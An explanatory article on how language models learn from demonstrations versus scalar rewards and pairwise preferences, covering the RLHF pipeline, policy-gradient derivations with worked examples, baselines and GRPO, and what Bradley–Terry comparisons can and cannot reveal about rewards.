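# Learning from labels versus learning from preferences and rewards

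## What do labels, rewards and comparisons each tell a learner?

Machine learning improves a program by adjusting it against examples, instead of having programmers write the rules by hand. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with the output the program should have produced, such as a photograph with the name of the animal it shows, or an English sentence with its French translation. In reinforcement learning, the program produces an output and receives a reward, which is a number for how good that output was. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) use both methods on the same model, usually one after the other, and the reward is often based on people's judgments about which of two texts is better.

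Which method fits a task depends largely on what people can supply, a distinction Barto and Dietterich draw in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*. People can read handwriting easily, even though they cannot explain how, so they can supply examples labeled with the right output. Hardly anyone can play master-level chess or run a national power grid, but people can score an attempt at either. Much of what users ask of a language model falls between these cases. Many people can both write a decent summary of a page and judge one, so it is not obvious whether a developer should pay them to write summaries or to judge them.

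### One post, three signals

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks what to bring and what to do on his first ever date, which is the next day with someone he met at a festival. They will cycle half an hour to the beach, but the weather is not good enough for a swim. He mentions in passing that he had a girlfriend for three years, without any actual dating.

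This post has no single correct summary. The poster's own summary, included in the dataset, mentions the three years and the terror. A model trained only on posters' summaries mentioned the beach and the request for advice but left out that this was a first date. A model also trained on human judgments included the first date, the cycling and the nerves, and used one of its few words to thank the reader. The judges' guidelines listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, roughly in order of importance, but gave no fixed rule for weighing one against another.

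A trainer could ask a person to write a summary of this post. This demonstration serves as a labelled target, which the model is trained to reproduce. The trainer could instead show the person a summary from the model and ask for a score out of seven, which is a scalar reward. Or the trainer could get a comparison by showing the person two summaries from the model and asking which is better.

Demonstrations, scores and comparisons all leave out information a learner could use. A demonstration specifies every word of a summary but doesn't show which words matter. The summary would have been about as good if the poster had written "nervous" instead of "terrified", but a model can't learn that from training on the original. Stiennon and colleagues criticise the usual supervised objective because it doesn't distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym, and because it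 pushes the model towards every human summary in the data, including the poor ones. A score of five out of seven reflects what the rater cared about, but it doesn't show whether the summary lost two points for the forgotten first date or for a clumsy phrase. A comparison provides even less information, because it shows only that one summary was judged better than the other, and they may both have been bad.

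### Instructive and evaluative feedback

Researchers call feedback *instructive* when it specifies the right output and *evaluative* when it grades the output the learner produced. Only evaluative feedback depends on what the learner did. The poster wrote his own summary before the model saw the post, so that summary stays the same whatever the model writes. The rater gave five out of seven to one particular summary. If the model had written another, the rater would have had to read that one and might have given it a three.

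Barto and Dietterich illustrate evaluative feedback with a person walking around looking for mobile phone reception. The signal indicator measures reception where the person is standing. It does not show where the best spot is, or even which direction leads to a better one, so the person has to keep moving and remember what worked. In a supervised version, somebody would give the person a set of example neighbourhoods with the best place to stand marked in each. Barto makes the general point in *Reinforcement Learning* that a reward does not identify the best action or show how to change the action just taken.

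A reinforcement learner has to explore, which means producing some outputs that turn out worse. As Barto and Dietterich observe, being the better of two alternatives is a relative property, so it can't be established by looking at only one of them. A person searching a telephone directory for a name, by contrast, can stop on finding it. A reinforcement learner also influences its own data, because it gets feedback only on what it tries. In supervised learning, the examples come from a fixed source, however badly the learner is doing.

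Labels also make error easier to measure than rewards do. With a labelled target, the trainer can see how far the output is from the target. With a reward, the natural measure of error would be the gap between the best available reward and the one received. But computing that gap requires knowing the best reward, and a trainer who already knew the best output would not need to search for it.

Anyone can turn a supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by giving larger rewards for smaller errors, but the reverse is not possible in general. Barto and Dietterich doubt that anyone would want to make this conversion, since it makes the problem harder. Barto reports that some researchers classify reinforcement learning as supervised learning, because a reward is a kind of supervision, while others classify it as unsupervised learning, because a reward is unlike the label on an example.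 He sees some truth in both views but accepts neither.

### What training adjusts

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers for any prompt. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that maps situations to actions. A language model can be treated as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the answer as the action.

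A *loss* is a number that measures how badly the model did on an example, and training is meant to reduce it. When the example is a demonstration, the loss is high if the model gave the demonstrator's tokens a low probability. The model consists of adjustable numbers called *parameters*, often billions of them. The *gradient* of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. Each training step computes the gradient and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

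The text of a demonstration determines the update, which makes the tokens in that text more probable. A reward comes with no text to copy, so the trainer has to construct the update from answers the policy sampled and the scores they received.

### Why collect comparisons at all?

Each comparison contains little information, but developers pay for many of them. The usual reason is that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that tone, politeness and creativity are hard to define with one "correct" answer, though people can often say which of two answers does better on them.

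The case for comparisons is strongest where nobody can demonstrate the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips. A person cannot easily show a robot with an unfamiliar body which forces to apply at which joints, but can watch two clips a second or two long and choose the one that looks more like a backflip. About 900 such choices, made in less than an hour, were enough.

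Comparisons save less time for text than this example suggests. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that comparing summaries was about twice as fast as writing them, excluding the time spent reading the passage, but only about 40% faster with reading included. The advantage grew to nearly threefold when people made three comparisons after a single reading. The time saved therefore depends a good deal on how much a person has to read before judging, and on whether they can make several judgments from one reading.

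A trainer may also prefer comparisons to scores because people score inconsistently, even though a score seems to give more information for the same reading. One rater's five is another's six, and someone who has just read ten dreadful summaries may be generous to the eleventh. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. They also tested the two without human inconsistency by fitting one reward predictor to comparisons and another to the simulator's true scores. On the robot tasks, comparisons still worked much better, probably because the true scores varied so widely in scale that they were hard to fit. On Atari video games, neither was consistently better. Comparisons can therefore have an advantage even without human inconsistency, but this depends on the task.

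Developers have mostly settled on comparisons. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the survey, they commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as side information. Some early projects asked people to mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer, but trained only on which answer they preferred. People still disagree when they make comparisons. When Stiennon and colleagues gave two of their hired judges the same pair of summaries, the judges agreed 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

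### The usual pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines demonstrations, comparisons and rewards in a fixed order. Most later accounts start from the version that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They began with GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained to predict the next token of internet text. It therefore continued text fluently but did not reliably do what a user asked.

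1. People write demonstrations, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to raise their probability token by token. The SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produces several answers to each of a new set of prompts, about 33,000 of them, and people rank the answers. They saw between four and nine at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.
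3. The trainer fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is a copy of the SFT model with the last layer, which would have produced token probabilities, replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the other, on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that a wider gap means a more likely preference.
4. The policy, starting as the SFT model, writes answers to a further 31,000 prompts for which the dataset contains no human labels at all. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

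In the last step, the trainer subtracts a penalty from each score. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues say that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores may mean very little for text that is far from its training data.

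A reward model scores the policy's answers because people could not score them fast enough. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of about 65,000 human comparisons, but each of their main reinforcement learning runs needed scores for a million summaries. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a learned reward cut the human feedback they needed by roughly a factor of a thousand.

The pipeline was developed over about five years. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, building on smaller experiments, showed that a reward learned from comparisons could train deep neural networks to play video games and control simulated robots. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries. Human judges preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. They could not afford to collect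 an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the result does not show that comparisons work better than demonstrations for the same money. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to a wide range of instructions, and their judges preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), drop the separate reward model. Others take the reward from a program that checks the answer.

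### A comparison is also a label

A preference is a label on a pair of answers, though the phrase "learning from labels versus learning from preferences" can suggest that it isn't a label at all. Ouyang and colleagues describe training the reward model with "the comparisons as labels", and Liu and colleagues treat reward modelling as a supervised learning problem. The input is a prompt with two answers, and the label is the answer the person chose. The usual supervised methods apply. Each example has a loss, and one can set some pairs aside and count how often the reward model picks the same answer as the person.

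In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another gives Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that politics can change and that the user should check recent sources. The person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. That preference is a full label for the reward model, which only has to score the Ramaphosa answer higher than the other one. It gives the policy much less information. The Ramaphosa answer is not a labelled target, because it only beat one weak rival and nobody wrote down the ideal answer. The person might well have preferred the name without the advice to check it.

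The same human judgment therefore serves as instructive feedback for the reward model and is used to produce evaluative feedback for the policy. The reward model learns from a fixed set of correct outputs. The policy then writes answers that no person has read, and the reward model scores each one. If the reward model has learned something false about what people prefer, such as that longer summaries are better, its scores will reflect that error as well as what it learned correctly.

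## How does a reward change the model when there is no correct answer to copy?

When there is no correct answer to copy, the trainer uses the reward to make some of the policy's own answers more probable and others less probable. A short derivation shows why this works and how similar the update is to the one a label would give.

### The two gradients

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. In SFT the trainer has a demonstration y\* and minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log π(y\* | x). Lowering this loss means moving the parameters in the direction

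∇ log π(y\* | x)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. This is the direction in which the log-probability of the demonstration rises fastest.

With a reward there is no y\*. The trainer can get a reward R(x, y) for any answer, and wants a high expected reward J, which is the average reward over all possible answers, weighted by how often the policy gives them:

J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y)

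Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient is Σ R(x, y) ∇π(y | x). There are far too many possible answers to add up this sum, and in this form it isn't an average over the policy's answers, so sampling a few of them doesn't estimate it. The log-derivative trick solves the problem. The derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, so ∇π = π ∇ log π, and

∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)

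The trainer samples answers from the model being trained, called the policy, multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by its reward, and averages the results. This average is a *policy gradient*. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) traces this form to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992.

Both updates use ∇ log π. SFT applies it to text that somebody else wrote, with a weight of one, while the policy gradient applies it to text the policy generated and weights it by the reward.

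Since the reward is only a multiplier, training doesn't require differentiating it. The reward can come from a person, a program that runs tests on code, or a reward model treated as a black box. This matters because a language model picks its tokens at random from a fixed list. There are no intermediate tokens between "Paris" and "Lyon", so we can't calculate how an answer's correctness would change if a chosen word changed slightly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong tasks as a workaround for this obstacle, which people use even though its objective is no better than the supervised one.

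### Three answers, one of them good

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only C is good, so it earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The network produces a number called a *logit* for each answer, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability. With respect to any other answer's logit, the gradient is the negative of that other answer's probability.

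If a label gives C as the correct answer, the supervised update to the three logits is therefore (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9).

Only C has a reward above zero, and the policy produces C a tenth of the time, so the expected policy gradient update is 0.1 × (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9), or (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09). It points in the same direction as the supervised update but is a tenth of the size. If C's probability were one in a million, the supervised update would push C up slightly harder than before, while the expected policy gradient update would be almost zero.

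Individual samples look much less like the supervised update. Suppose the trainer first subtracts 0.1, the policy's average reward on this prompt, from every reward:

| Sampled answer | How often | Reward minus 0.1 | Change to the logits of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | −0.1 | −0.04, +0.03, +0.01 |
| B | 30% | −0.1 | +0.06, −0.07, +0.01 |
| C | 10% | +0.9 | −0.54, −0.27, +0.81 |

Sampling A raises the logit of B, another wrong answer. Sampling B raises A's logit six times as much as C's. Adding the B row to the logits slightly lowers the probability of C, from 0.100 to 0.099, while adding the C row raises it to 0.28. Weighted by how often they occur, the three rows average to (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09), so the update is right on average, even though most single samples change the policy very little and some change it in the wrong direction.

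Training on labels and training on rewards can also produce different policies. If 60% of demonstrators answer A and 40% answer B, the SFT loss is lowest when the policy gives A and B in those proportions. If the policy instead gets a reward of 1 for matching a randomly chosen demonstrator, its expected reward is highest when it always answers A. *SanSi* (2026) makes this point about models that state probabilities, arguing that a 0/1 reward trains the answer but not the probability unless the trainer also penalizes misplaced confidence.

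### Baselines and advantages

The 0.1 in the table is a *baseline*, a number that the trainer subtracts from the reward before multiplying by ∇ log π. The probabilities of all answers always add up to one, so the average of ∇ log π over the policy's answers is the gradient of one, which is zero. Multiplying ∇ log π by any baseline still gives an average of zero, so subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update.

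A baseline can greatly reduce the noise, though. Suppose the grader gives 11 for a good answer and 10 for a bad one. Without a baseline, sampling A changes the logits by (+4, −3, −1), a large push towards a wrong answer. Every answer gets such a push when it is sampled, and over enough samples the pushes cancel out, leaving the same small average change as before. But the variance is about 600 times what it would be with a baseline of 10.1.

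An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the expected reward for that prompt. The trainer weights each answer by its advantage, which makes the answer more probable if it scored above the policy's average on that prompt and less probable if it scored below.

The expected reward is a good baseline but not the best one. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), earlier theory showed that it achieves most of the possible reduction in variance. In the A, B, C example, it achieves about two thirds. The variance is 0.113 with no baseline, 0.094 with the expected reward of 0.1 as the baseline, and 0.084 with the best baseline, 0.23. Han and Hu suspect that the shortfall is larger for language models. The best baseline gives more weight to answers with large gradients. Longer answers have larger gradients, and length is often correlated with reward.

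### Comparing answers within a group

The expected reward for a prompt is unknown and must be estimated, for example by training a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many developers now use for reasoning tasks, needs no second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25. Subtracting it gives +0.75 for the right answers and −0.25 for the wrong ones, which become about +1.73 and −0.58 after the division.

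The proof that a baseline adds no bias requires the baseline to be independent of the answer it applies to, but the group mean includes that answer's own reward. A leave-one-out baseline avoids this by averaging only the rewards of the other seven answers. Han and Hu show that the choice between the two makes almost no difference. Before any division by the standard deviation, the group-mean update is exactly 7/8 of the leave-one-out update, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for that.

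*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises a different problem. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group causes no update. Only mixed groups cause updates, and they make hard prompts look easier than they are. A prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time has an average success rate of about 18% in its mixed groups. Right answers to hard prompts then get less credit than their true advantage, and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. Reweighting the advantages to correct for this improved GRPO and its variants on five mathematics benchmarks. The title overstates the result, since the unanimous groups would have added nothing anyway and the update averaged over all groups is still unbiased. The benchmark gains may only mean that giving hard prompts more weight helps.

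The proof also assumes that the answers come from exactly the policy in training. Developers usually generate answers with separate software built for speed, and its rounding gives slightly different probabilities. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) consider a grader that gives every answer a reward of 1. This reward should leave the policy unchanged on average, and it does when the probabilities match. With a slight mismatch, each update pulls the policy towards the copy that generates the answers. The trainer then refreshes that copy from the policy, and the error compounds. Subtracting the group mean shrinks this drift but doesn't remove it.

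Their correction subtracts the average of ∇ log π itself at each token. They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter model, rounding the generator very coarsely to make the mismatch severe. The correction reached 30% accuracy, while the best alternative reached 12% and the rest stayed below 5%. With milder rounding, the uncorrected policy gradient trained stably and reached 58%. SFT can use text from a different model without this problem, because the source of the text stays fixed while the policy moves towards it.

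### From one method to the other

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that SFT can be rewritten as a policy gradient. In this version, answers are sampled from the policy, and only an exact copy of the demonstration earns a reward, equal to one divided by the copy's probability. In the example, C comes up a tenth of the time and earns a reward of 10, so the expected update is (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9), the same as with a label. Training this way would be impractical because a policy would almost never reproduce a long demonstration word for word. But the equivalence shows that SFT multiplies an ordinary reward by a factor that grows as the demonstration becomes less probable.

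The policy gradient can also match the SFT update in everything but size. A trainer can sample answers from the model, discard the failures and fine-tune on the rest. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as rejection sampling, which uses the same loss as SFT on demonstrations. A policy gradient with 0/1 rewards and no baseline also uses only the successes, because it multiplies each failure by zero. It divides the total by the number of samples, whereas SFT divides by the number of successes. If C is the only success in ten samples, the policy gradient is (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09) and the supervised update is (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9).

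The match is exact only while the samples come from the current policy. Rejection sampling usually draws a fixed pool from the original model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes that the trainer may then have to reject many samples, and that the model can overfit to those that remain. A policy that keeps sampling as it improves produces a higher share of successes and a continuing supply of new text.

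*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares these methods by the weight each gives a prompt. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, each method multiplies the gradient of p by a weight, which is 1 for the plain policy gradient, 1/p for maximum likelihood (the supervised objective) and 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO. At a success rate of 10%, these weights are 1, 10 and about 3.3, so GRPO falls between the other two on hard prompts. At 90%, the GRPO weight is again about 3.3 while the maximum likelihood weight is only 1.1, so GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts the policy nearly always solves.

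### Two ways to use the identity

Wu and colleagues think SFT often generalises poorly because the 1/probability multiplier pushes the model too hard to fit improbable tokens. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the multiplier by multiplying the loss on each token by that token's current probability, which takes one line of code. In the example, DFT shrinks the label's update to (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09). This equals the expected policy gradient but requires no sampling.

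They trained five models on up to 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged the accuracy over five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, went from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. On one set of olympiad problems, SFT lowered its accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. Llama-3.2-3B, which could do very little of this mathematics before training, went from 1.2% to 3.2% with SFT and 4.7% with DFT. DFT's small gain here is consistent with its arithmetic, because it learns little from tokens to which the model assigns low probability. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found another weakness of DFT, which is that the policy drifts steadily away from its starting distribution.

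*One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar update by sampling. At each position in a demonstration, the researchers draw 256 candidate tokens from the policy and give a reward of 1 to those that match the demonstrated token and −0.1 to the rest. All five models they tried had higher average mathematics scores than with SFT, by 1.2 to 8.6 points. They attribute the gain to using the model's own samples. But adding 0.1 to every reward, which makes the reward for a mismatch zero, doesn't change the update on average. Their expected update is therefore close to the DFT one, though not identical, because they sample a little more randomly than the policy would. The change in weighting from SFT might explain much of the gain.

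*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* instead brings the 1/p weight into reinforcement learning. Its method, MaxRL, divides by the number of successes rather than the number of samples. The first test was image classification, where the exact supervised gradient is available for comparison. With a reward of 1 for the right class, REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from a low starting accuracy, even with a great many samples per image. Training on the labels improved accuracy steadily, and MaxRL came close to matching it with enough samples. On mathematics problems, with two language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. The MaxRL models were also 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as the GRPO models at finding a correct answer by repeated sampling, given a perfect checker to identify it.

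DFT thus improves on SFT by removing the weight that MaxRL adds to reinforcement learning. The two changes are compatible because the weights depend on different probabilities. In DFT, it is the probability of a particular token in someone else's text. A rare token may be an arbitrary choice of words, such as "terrified" where "nervous" would do, so extra weight on it often isn't worth having. In MaxRL, it is the probability of getting the problem right in any words, and training reinforces the model's own text, so extra weight on a rare success seems worthwhile.

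### Learning from wrong answers

SFT can only leave bad answers out of the dataset, but a policy gradient with a baseline can learn from them by giving them a negative weight. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training only on wrong answers, by lowering their probability, often matched or beat GRPO and PPO, an older policy-gradient algorithm, both of which also learn from right answers.

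Lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises the probability of other answers, mostly those that were already likely. This helps if the next most likely answer is good. In the example it isn't, so sampling B mainly raises the probability of A. *BroRL* (2025) derives the general condition: after a batch of poor rewards, the answers that weren't sampled become more likely, which does harm when the wrong ones among them hold most of the probability. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) addresses this problem by applying a stronger penalty only when the wrong token was the model's top choice, since penalising a lower-ranked token can make the top one even more likely.

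Negative weights are also risky on old data. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a trainer who keeps penalising the same stored answer can lower its log-probability indefinitely and damage the rest of the model. When the policy generates its own data, an answer that has become improbable stops appearing, so training stops penalising it. Marek and Ryabinin found that training on a fixed dataset was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When the policy generated fresh answers through a slightly mismatched sampler, those rewards were the least stable, and rewards centred on the group mean were the most stable.

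### Answers the policy never gives

A policy gradient can only reinforce what the policy samples. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps, although the code had no bug. The task was far too hard for the model, so every answer in every group failed and every advantage was zero.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group of G answers contains both successes and failures as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's success rate. For groups of eight, this is 57% when the policy succeeds on a tenth of its attempts and 0.8% when it succeeds on one in a thousand. A prompt the policy always solves is as useless for training as one it never solves. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that a GRPO dataset therefore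 has fewer useful tasks than its size suggests. Its own dataset had 919 training tasks, and the model learned mainly from those it solved only some of the time.

Cleverer algorithms may not help when a model never earns a reward. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a map with ten branches of ten points each, and asked for the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The model never succeeded, even after training with a plain policy gradient, two methods that give credit for individual steps, or one that encourages varied answers. When they mixed in an equal number of maps with five branches of five points, which the model could sometimes solve, it learned to solve the large maps too, with the plain algorithm unchanged. So training can raise the probability of an answer the model has never given, if that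 answer shares enough with ones it has given. Not every easy task works, though, and with two-branch maps in the mix, the model often learned to check two branches and then give up.

Another remedy is to add a hint to the prompt. Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints for problems on which every answer failed. They reward it for hints that the first model does not rely on heavily, because an answer that depends heavily on the hint teaches the model little about solving the problem alone. For example, "Try factoring the left-hand side" is a better hint than the factorisation itself. Their method outperformed GRPO and earlier hint-based methods.

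Demonstrations don't have this problem, because a label can teach an answer the policy would not have produced in a million attempts. Softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, and the supervised update is strongest when the probability is lowest. Trainers often use a little SFT for this purpose. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* briefly used supervised training in its maze experiments so that the model could solve at least some mazes before reinforcement learning began.

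## What does a comparison reveal, and what does it leave undetermined?

A policy gradient needs a number for every answer, but people mostly supply comparisons. To turn comparisons into numbers, the trainer has to assume something about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

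P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

### Fitting rewards to comparisons

The trainer looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. The likelihood of the data is the product of σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons, and maximising it is the same as minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The gradient from each comparison widens the gap in favour of the chosen answer, and its size equals the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. If the gap between A and B is 1, a win for A raises it with a gradient of size 0.27, and a win for B lowers it with a gradient of size 0.73. When A wins 73% of the time, these effects balance and the gap stays at 1.

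This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Suppose the reward of a summary is a weighted sum of its features, such as its length and whether it mentions the first date. The difference in reward between two summaries is then a weighted sum of the differences between their features, with the same weights. The statisticians' survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward modelling this way. A reward model's features come from the language model (4,096 numbers for each prompt and answer in LLaMA 7B, an older open model), and training usually adjusts them along with the weights.

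A feature that both answers share cancels out of the comparison. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore can't show whether the model handles one prompt better than another. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states formally, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. These constants do no harm in a policy gradient, because a baseline for each prompt removes them.

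Suppose judges comparing three summaries of one post prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. In the model, each 73% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1, so the rewards could be 2, 1 and 0. The gap between A and C is then 2, and the model predicts that judges would prefer A 88% of the time. Rewards of 7, 6 and 5 would give the same predictions, because adding 5 to every reward leaves the gaps unchanged.

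### Where the scale comes from

The size of these gaps comes entirely from the 27% of judgments that went the other way. Suppose a more careful panel ranks the summaries in the same order but prefers A to B, and B to C, 88% of the time. Both gaps are now 2, although the summaries haven't changed. A fitted gap depends on both how much better an answer is and how reliably people notice, and the two can't be separated using comparisons alone.

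If the judges always agree, the comparisons reveal only the order of the options. A reward gap of 5 makes a unanimous result 99.3% likely, and any larger gap makes it likelier still. In practice, something else has to limit the gap, such as a cap on the size of the rewards or an early end to training.

The scale of the rewards matters when the trainer subtracts a KL penalty, because doubling every difference in reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. It doesn't affect which answer to a prompt scores highest on reward alone.

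The size of the difference between outcomes also matters when a choice has uncertain results. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe an agent that can play safe for a reward of 0 or gamble on a coin flip, where losing gives a reward of -10. The gamble is better than playing safe, on average, if winning gives 11, but worse if winning gives 9. A perfectly consistent judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so that judge's comparisons of these outcomes can't show which action is best, however many are collected.

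If judges make mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the frequency of those mistakes would eventually reveal how much a win is worth. They would prefer safety to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. A realistic dataset would be far too small to show this difference unless it also included outcomes of intermediate value.

### Preferences that no reward fits

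The prediction that A beats C 88% of the time can be tested. Suppose people compare the two and A wins only 60% of the time. No three rewards give 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 60% for A over C. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit has a reward gap of about 0.46 between A and B and the same gap between B and C. It predicts 61%, 61% and 72%, which is wrong for all three pairs.

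*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the general form of this compromise. Training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's true preference probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If nobody had compared A with C, the same people would have produced gaps of 1 and 1. So when the model is wrong, the choice of pairs affects both the reward that training finds and how precisely it is estimated.

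More data does not eliminate the error that arises when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. In a synthetic test, Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. When the model held, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When they deliberately violated the model's assumptions, the error fell from 10.2 to 6.6 points, and part of the remaining error would persist with any number of comparisons.

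They also point out that the model is exactly right if the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two sources, such as a good model and a bad one. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the good source is to produce it than the bad one is. This condition fails if somebody writes the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, which is a natural way to build a dataset.

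Preferences can be circular, with answer A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If each beats the next 73% of the time, the best-fitting reward function gives all three the same reward. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, suggest aiming instead for a *von Neumann winner*, a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. Here, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. They show that a learner can find such a policy by playing against a copy of itself, without fitting a reward.

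A forced choice also hides some judgments that people could have given. One driving route may be faster and another safer, and a person may refuse to rank them. If the trainer requires a choice, the answers may split evenly, just as they would for two nearly identical routes. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people mark a pair as equivalent or as incomparable, and fit a separate reward for each objective. However, they prove that with two or more objectives, any model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a loss that is not convex in the reward gaps, so training can settle on a poor solution. There is also no longer a single best policy, but a set of policies that trade off the objectives differently.

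### Which ambiguities affect the policy

Many rewards can fit the same data perfectly, and it often doesn't matter which one the trainer gets. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out exactly which rewards fit each kind of data. They consider tasks with many steps, such as a robot finding its way through a building, and assume unlimited data and a correct model of the person supplying it.

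Under these assumptions, comparisons reveal almost as much as scores. Suppose a person either gives the exact total reward of every complete attempt or makes Bradley–Terry comparisons between complete attempts. Neither kind of feedback determines the reward of impossible steps or rules out *potential shaping*, in which the reward adds a bonus when the robot enters a room and subtracts it when the robot leaves. Shaping never changes which policy is best. Comparisons also leave undetermined a constant added to every total, but nothing else. The advantage of scores must therefore lie in how much data they need or how well people can give them.

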